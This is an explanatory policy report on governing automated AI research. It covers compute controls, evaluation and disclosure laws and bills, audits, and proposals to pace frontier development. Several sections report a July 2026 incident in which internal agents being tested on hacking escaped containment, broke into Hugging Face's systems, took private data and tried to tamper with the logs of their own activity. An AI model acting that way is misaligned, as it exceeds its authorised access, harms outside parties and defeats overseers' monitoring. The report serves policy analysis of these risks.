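# Governing self-improving AI: compute controls, evaluation requirements and the case for pausing frontier development

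## What automated AI research is and why it raises a policy question

In automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D), AI systems do the work of building AI. They write the code, run the experiments and, to a smaller extent, choose what to try next. Until early 2025, people did nearly all of this work. Now frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, leave most of the coding and a growing part of the research to their own models. If AI systems eventually take over all of the work, they will design and build more capable successors, which will then do the same. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about what, if anything, the law should require before that happens.

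The mathematician I. J. Good speculated in 1966 about a machine clever enough to design better machines than people could. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported the findings of a workshop on automated AI research. By then, leading companies relied on AI throughout their research, and some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming.

### How a frontier model is made, and who does the work

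A frontier model is a very large neural network. In a training run, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts that data well. Further training, called reinforcement learning, rewards it for completing tasks. Training takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations performed.

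A training run requires a lot of skilled labour. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this labour into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose which ideas to pursue. AI has progressed much further in running experiments than in choosing which ones to run.

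The gap shows up in Anthropic's own tests. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. (The size of the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speedup of real training.)

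The evidence that AI can choose experiments is weaker. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

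In another test, Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The second figure is probably the better measure of how far AI is from directing research on its own.

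Other developers describe a similar split. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents produce. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Nine of the people who built *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and web search, rated how independently AI could handle 11 kinds of development work. The ratings ranged from level 2 to level 4 on a five-level scale, with operational tasks rated well above design.

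### How much of the work AI does

People most often quote the share of code that AI writes. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) puts the share above 90% by November. Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

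Neither number measures productivity. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2025 that AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Researchers also spend only part of their day coding.

In July, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, worked out what the eightfold rise would imply. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model (a Cobb-Douglas production function) gives an overall speedup of 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may well be too generous. They also leave out any help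 with work other than coding, which biases them downward. A two- to threefold gain per researcher is therefore a reasonable but very uncertain estimate. The median guess among 130 Anthropic research staff in March was higher, at about fourfold, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

A more direct measure is how much of the whole job AI handles. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Level 5 is full autonomy.

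*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) applies this scale to Anthropic's own work. Claude led 26% of the company's R&D work in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the starting share at 1% in March, while Pistillo and colleagues put it below 1% in February, so the rise took about half a year by either account. Yang reports in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none had reached level 5.

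These are one company's ratings of itself, on a scale that Epoch AI calls quite subjective. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the 26% that companies are increasingly handing high-level decisions to AI, including decisions about safety and deployment. The scale does not support that inference, because a person still approves the output at level 4. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

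OpenAI instead compares how much time agents and people spend working. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the ratio was 5.7 by November. An agent's workday may be worth much less than a person's. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

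### The feedback loop

Automating AI research raises concerns that automation in other industries has not, because the AI it produces can do the next round of research. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe this loop roughly as follows.

1. A developer trains a model that can do research tasks, and runs many copies of it at once. This adds to the research workforce.
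2. The larger workforce finds software advances, such as better algorithms and better training data. Many of these raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields.
3. The developer builds the advances into a new model, which is better at research or cheaper to run, or both. The same chips now support a larger or more skilled workforce, and the next round begins.

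The workforce in the first step could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. A model uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a day, so this compute could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Their estimate assumes that expert-level models, which do not exist yet, would need about as much compute to run as today's models.

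A company can put an improved model back to work almost immediately, so this loop does not have to wait for better hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture. But several things could slow or stop it. Good ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and others take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on whether the extra research labour outweighs diminishing returns. Economists express this balance as a single number, r.

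Several stages of this process are easily confused. Under partial automation, AI does much of the work while people set the direction and judge the results, as happens at the leading companies now. Under full automation, AI does all of it. Pistillo and colleagues add that full automation requires authority as well as ability, because a company has handed over its research completely only when no person directs, reviews or authorises it. Recursive self-improvement follows if fully automated research keeps producing more capable successors.

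An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Epoch AI notes that it could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be helping a great deal by then. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) faulted the company for overlooking that possibility. Full automation might also come without an explosion, if the frictions are strong enough.

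### What people fear and hope for

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could cause harm. In the first, capabilities grow faster than society can steer them or adapt. Dangers that would have arisen over decades, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and mass disruption of jobs, would arrive close together, and some defences would not keep pace. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines.

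The second harm is loss of oversight and control. As people do less of the research, they lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build. Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the extreme possible outcomes.

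They illustrate the risk with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running roughly 1,200 internal agents on tests of their hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated. The agents went beyond their task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained private information and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it tightened security and monitoring.

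The third harm is weaker checks on power. Courts, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. Within a country, automating key state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs.

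The same speed-up could bring benefits forward by years or decades. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and new forms of manufacturing. OpenAI expects cheaper access to advanced AI, stronger defences for critical infrastructure and, most relevant here, automated researchers that work on safety. It is unclear how quickly these benefits would reach ordinary people. Anthropic points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researcher. Some of the harms would be delayed too, and Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains remain slow.

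### Why ordinary regulation struggles

Regulators can usually inspect cars and medicines before they go on sale, which is when most of the danger begins. The danger from automated AI research can begin before release, because developers often use their best models internally first, and the feedback loop would run during that internal use. The agents in the July incident were also internal. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify what companies must report. Much of the public evidence comes from companies that chose to publish it, and each uses its own metrics.

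Even outsiders invited to examine a company have trouble sharing what they learn. Anthropic gave METR unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which AP (2026) summarised as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so the public can read METR's conclusions without seeing most of the basis for them. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law could also find that the technology it debated is several generations old, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their powers in advance.

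Most proposals draw on three instruments. Compute controls track or limit the computing power used for AI, for instance by imposing duties on any training run above a FLOP threshold. Evaluation requirements oblige developers to run structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, or to let outsiders run them, before a step such as internal deployment or release. A pause temporarily stops the training or deployment of more capable models, whereas a ban has no end date unless the law sets one. Compute attracts particular interest because Anthropic considers it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

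People combine these instruments very differently, and their views fall into four broad positions:

- Require disclosure and testing, so that governments and the public can see what is happening inside the companies. OpenAI, for one, says the law should make developers track their progress toward recursive self-improvement in public.
- Build the means to slow down. Supporters want pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier development, usually on stated conditions and together with others. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.
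- Stop now, before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.
- Press ahead without new restrictions, on the view that the costs of holding AI back outweigh the risks of going on.

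## The case for mandatory disclosure and testing

Supporters of mandatory disclosure first argue that outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies. When a company sells an AI model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company that built it produces none of these signals.

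Internal models can also be riskier than the public versions. Companies often loosen the safeguards for their own staff, and some use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Unlike a customer's chatbot, an internal model may be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

The case for mandatory disclosure and testing holds whether or not one wants AI to slow down. A government that may one day limit automated research needs to know when to do so, and one that would rather leave it alone needs a way to find out if that goes badly. Chan and colleagues make visibility their first priority because AI companies hold most of the data on whether an intelligence explosion is likely or has begun. They want, for example, to know how a company divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute to run AI researchers. Economists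 need that breakdown to estimate r, the number that determines whether progress speeds up or fades.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, is warier of slowing AI down but still recommends disclosure laws. It looked for measures that would have few downsides, or bring other benefits, if automated research turned out to be harmless.

Disclosure helps only if it is accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot earn well-founded trust, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. So companies should report what they are doing, and an independent party should check those reports. Lawmakers have so far done much more about reporting than about independent checks.

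### What existing laws require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed rules for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act comes with a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, detailed commitments that companies can sign to show they comply.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
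| Compute line | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes "systemic risk" |
| Revenue line for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Varies with the type of incident |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Confidential risk summaries every three months | Probably covered in most cases |
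| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 mainly makes companies write down their safety procedures and follow them. The statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires each large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors, and decides whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

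The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

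SB 53 lets each company pick its own tests and thresholds instead of setting a safety standard or requiring any particular test. METR notes that the commitments in a company's framework are then legally binding. This gives companies a reason to promise less. The fines are also small. For a company just over the revenue cutoff, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

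The same law protects some whistleblowers. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents may take their concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on what the company has done. Other employees can still report breaches of the law, but they do not get the new protection for reporting dangers that involve no breach.

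New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to California's law, but it adds a register. Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. California has no register, so it has to work out for itself which companies its law covers. RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law.

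The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, but Kwon and Casper argue that the Act covers it indirectly. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Duties for general-purpose models begin when the company places the model on the market, and one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes) counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent is usually such a system because it needs tools and access to the company's computers. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a system built to speed up commercial development should not qualify.

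Nobody has tested this reading. Even if it is correct, regulators would learn little about a model used only inside the company. Under the Code, companies are supposed to assess risk throughout a model's life, but they have to report its capabilities and test results in detail only when they place it on the market. Before then, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's procedures.

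### Why the July 2026 incident triggered no duty to report

In July, OpenAI's internal agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face. IFP concludes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. RAISE had not yet taken effect, but SB 53 had been in force for six months. It obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

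1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and death or bodily injury results. The agents obtained private information, but nobody reported an injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the harm has to be on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again there was no injury.
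4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The last form comes closest. The agents tried to tamper with the records of their own activity, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. The exception for deception tests may not apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking ability. To be reportable, the episode would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement first, and SB 53 doesn't assign an outside body to check it. IFP's conclusion is therefore a little too firm. A cautious company might have decided to report the episode, but under the law it could easily have justified not reporting it.

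The public would not have learned much from a report in any case, because it would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, and SB 53 exempts such reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. OpenAI published its own account in July.

An earlier text of the New York bill would have fitted the incident better. In the version on the New York State Senate website, a "safety incident" had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody had to have been hurt. The first kind of incident listed was a frontier model acting autonomously. The position in Europe is less clear. The Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model, but only if the Act covers the model.

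### How internal models escape the rules

Better definitions would solve part of the problem. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. It could refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, or how much the company relies on the results. A model can also move gradually from experiment to daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it, although most of the rules assume that someone does.

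The timing of reports is a further weakness. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily through February while giving it new tools. By March it may be far more capable. If each change is too small to matter under the company's own criteria, the company does not have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. The summary does not have to include test data, so the state cannot check it.

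The hardest problem to fix is that regulators cannot ask about systems they do not know exist. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than any state can demand. But the department would first have to know which companies to ask. New York's register would identify developers without showing what systems they are running. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying noncompliant models, and it defines deployment as release outside the company. A developer could therefore run a very capable internal system for years, in breach of the law, without anyone finding out.

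### The federal bills

The most ambitious disclosure bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are among its sponsors, and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates its introduction to 23 July. It is a stand-alone version of part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

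- Every developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would publish a report with each release. It would also report critical safety incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.
- Large developers, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would publish a framework, join a public register, send in quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and hire an outside auditor every year.
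- Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would also hire a government-licensed verifier. It would assess whether their safety measures are good enough, including for internal use, and report at least every six months.

The July incident would probably have triggered a report under this bill, because loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt. But the bill does not define loss of control. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add wording on containment.

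Under the tiers, a company would be audited only if it exceeded both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape the audits. Outsiders would also know least about that laboratory's models. The Commerce official in charge could raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them, which is the opposite of what would be needed if training keeps getting more efficient.

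Penalties would be much heavier than California's, at up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or internal use, but only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes this as seeing a lot but acting only on large events. Another incident like July's would lead to a report but might not justify a suspension order.

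In exchange, states would lose most of their power in this area. The bill would stop them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting. This would probably displace most of RAISE and SB 53. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has no time limit. If Congress replaced the state laws and then underfunded the federal system, disclosure could become weaker than it is now.

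None of these duties specifically covers the automation of AI research. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closer. IFP quotes a clause that would require reports on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The clause applies to what a model does "when unprompted", which, read literally, could exclude the normal case, where staff tell a model to do research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of the law or dangers to public safety. It would matter most where the other rules depend on a company's own judgement, since an employee may be the only person able to dispute it.

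Congress has moved slowly. In August, Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law on the last day, companies would have until January 2028 to hire their first auditors, two months before OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher.

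### Stronger proposals

Many supporters of disclosure want to go further than these bills. One proposal is a standard set of indicators. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14, covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and how well people oversee the research. The oversight measures are meant to track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more work to review, or narrow it by freeing researchers to review more or giving them better tools.

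No single indicator is reliable, so they are meant for use together. If a company lets AI make more high-stakes decisions, that may be fine. If errors in the AI's work are also getting past reviewers more often, it is a warning sign. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments start by collecting four indicators in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals:

- how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions
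- how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' controls
- how companies divide their compute among different uses
- what share of research spending goes on capital, such as compute, instead of labour

Supporters disagree about whether the law should require this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider compulsory reporting of such indicators. IFP would leave most of them to voluntary publication and industry norms, and reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblowing and the documents that set out how a model should behave. But under a voluntary system, companies are least likely to publish their numbers when they look alarming or give away a lead, which is when governments most need them. The case for compulsory reporting of these indicators is therefore stronger than IFP allows, at least for confidential reports.

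Another proposal is to test models before companies use them internally, not only before release. Chan and colleagues suggest that accredited private auditors or a government body could run the tests. It is hard to know whether such tests would reveal the danger. Internal use also often has no clear starting point, so a workable rule would need a definite trigger, such as the first time staff let a model start training runs by itself.

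Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go beyond testing to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would have access to confidential records and staff. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At level 1, the highest reached today, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. For now, audits can catch mistakes and loose practices much more reliably than deliberate deception.

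AI systems change so quickly that an audit can be out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to expire automatically when those conditions change. Continuous automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, and major releases and serious incidents would prompt new reviews.

Regulators could also place their own people inside the companies. Chan and colleagues point to two American models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, where they see monitoring data in real time, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. A resident supervisor at an AI company would see new systems as staff began to use them, which would largely solve the regulator's problem of not knowing what to ask for. No other proposal addresses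 that problem as directly, but resident supervision would require officials who understand frontier research, and few governments have many of them.

In the United States, such staff would most likely come from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the federal government. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff. (The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has suggested $50–100 million.) CAISI would post staff inside the companies, organise a network of outside evaluators and report directly to a senior official. IFP considers this independence more important than the size of the budget. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure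 advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Trade secrets, cost and capture

The most common worry about disclosure is that it would give away valuable research, including to Chinese companies. IFP replies that the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of the general technical facts already. It accepts that facts about one company's automation are more sensitive, but thinks the public interest in them outweighs this. It would keep details of new breakthroughs out of public reports. The laws and bills also let companies redact trade secrets, and the FRONTIER Act would let them require auditors to read documents on site without taking notes. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to try to break into their systems.

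These replies are convincing for reports to governments and auditors but weaker for public disclosure, because the facts that best show how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals. Anthropic gave that reason for its redactions to METR's October assessment. Confidential reporting avoids the problem, but it requires the public to trust whoever reads the reports.

Cost has already shaped the law. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that SB 53's supporters dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, to satisfy opponents. The usual reply is to place the heaviest duties on the few companies that can easily afford them, as the FRONTIER Act does. For those companies, delay may matter more than money. Making every internal model wait for an outside test would slow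 research, including safety research. Kwon and Casper warn that badly drawn rules could discourage useful experiments. A requirement to report after the fact would hinder research much less than a requirement to test beforehand, and people can support one without supporting the other.

The last objection is regulatory capture, in which the companies come to control the people meant to check them. The danger is real because there are few companies and few experts, and the companies pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want new ways of paying for audits, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The FRONTIER Act includes some of these safeguards. Verifiers would have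 to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were still independent. But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits, even after a catastrophe, which removes one of the main reasons for an auditor to be careful.

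Officials could also misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. A law that only requires disclosure carries less of this risk, since it gives officials no power to stop anyone's research. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are riskier, though provisional orders lapse after at most 45 days and developers can challenge final ones in court.

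## The case for building the means to slow down

Disclosure and testing could show a government that automated research had become dangerous, but they would not give it a way to respond. Many people inside the AI companies now want to prepare a response in advance, so that companies and countries could slow down together if they needed to. They don't think anyone should have to stop today, and some allow that a slowdown may never be needed.

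Supporters argue that a company or country that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so everyone may keep going even if everyone would rather slow down. An agreement could solve this, but writing its rules, appointing inspectors and working out how to detect cheating could take years, while an intelligence explosion might take only months. IFP adds that governments without a plan would probably improvise under public pressure, with measures such as a ban on AI data centres, which would also take compute away from useful work.

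### Anthropic's conditional offer

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expects that it would slow or pause its own development if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. For this, developers would need systems to check that others around the world had really slowed down and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead.

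This is an expectation, not a promise. Neither condition holds today, so the offer requires nothing of Anthropic for now, although the company also pledged to help build the missing systems.

Anthropic could pause on its own immediately, but it argues that this would mostly change which company was in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each would be tempted to cheat, because whoever carried on could take the lead, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

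Anthropic left three design questions open: what triggers a pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. The answers depend on one another. A vague trigger leaves almost every decision to the adjudicator, and a pause could turn into a ban if nobody has agreed what lifts it.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal published in 2023 by the research organisation GovAI, examined how developers could pause together if one of them discovered that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Many people were already calling for tests of such capabilities, but few had worked out what should happen after a bad result.

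### The employees' letter

On 28 July, shortly after news of the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might speed up AI progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this research.

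The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. They also did not propose a speed limit, a threshold or a date. This let people with very different views sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to plan how to carry one out. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

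A copy of the list saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that SpaceX's AI laboratory was conspicuously missing.

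Mowshowitz also quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter by the first evening. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers think, but we can infer little from it about their colleagues' views.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the US government.

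### From wanting the option to wanting to use it

Amodei (2026) soon went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities now. One reason was that AI's growing role in building AI had made progress much faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the incident but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

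The essay set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training processes.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

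Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow development. Amodei also stressed that pacing would not halt training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

The four largest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Turning these endorsements into an agreement is harder. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles.

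In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation should include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This fits poorly with the June essay, in which Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if its rivals did. Perhaps Amodei doubts that anyone will meet the June conditions. But a government negotiating on the basis of the June offer would want to know whether it still includes a full pause.

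### How pacing would work

IFP complained in August that "pacing" was a vague term that could cover many policies. It suggested turning the idea into a procedure:

1. Identify the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks.
2. Set a threshold for each activity, based on careful analysis, and plan in advance what should happen if a company crosses it.
3. When a company crosses a threshold, encourage it to move compute and staff out of that activity. They could go to research on making AI safer, to society's defences against its misuse, or to wider use of the models that already exist.

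CAISI would write the guidelines with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent evaluators. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to keep companies commercially viable while they move their resources.

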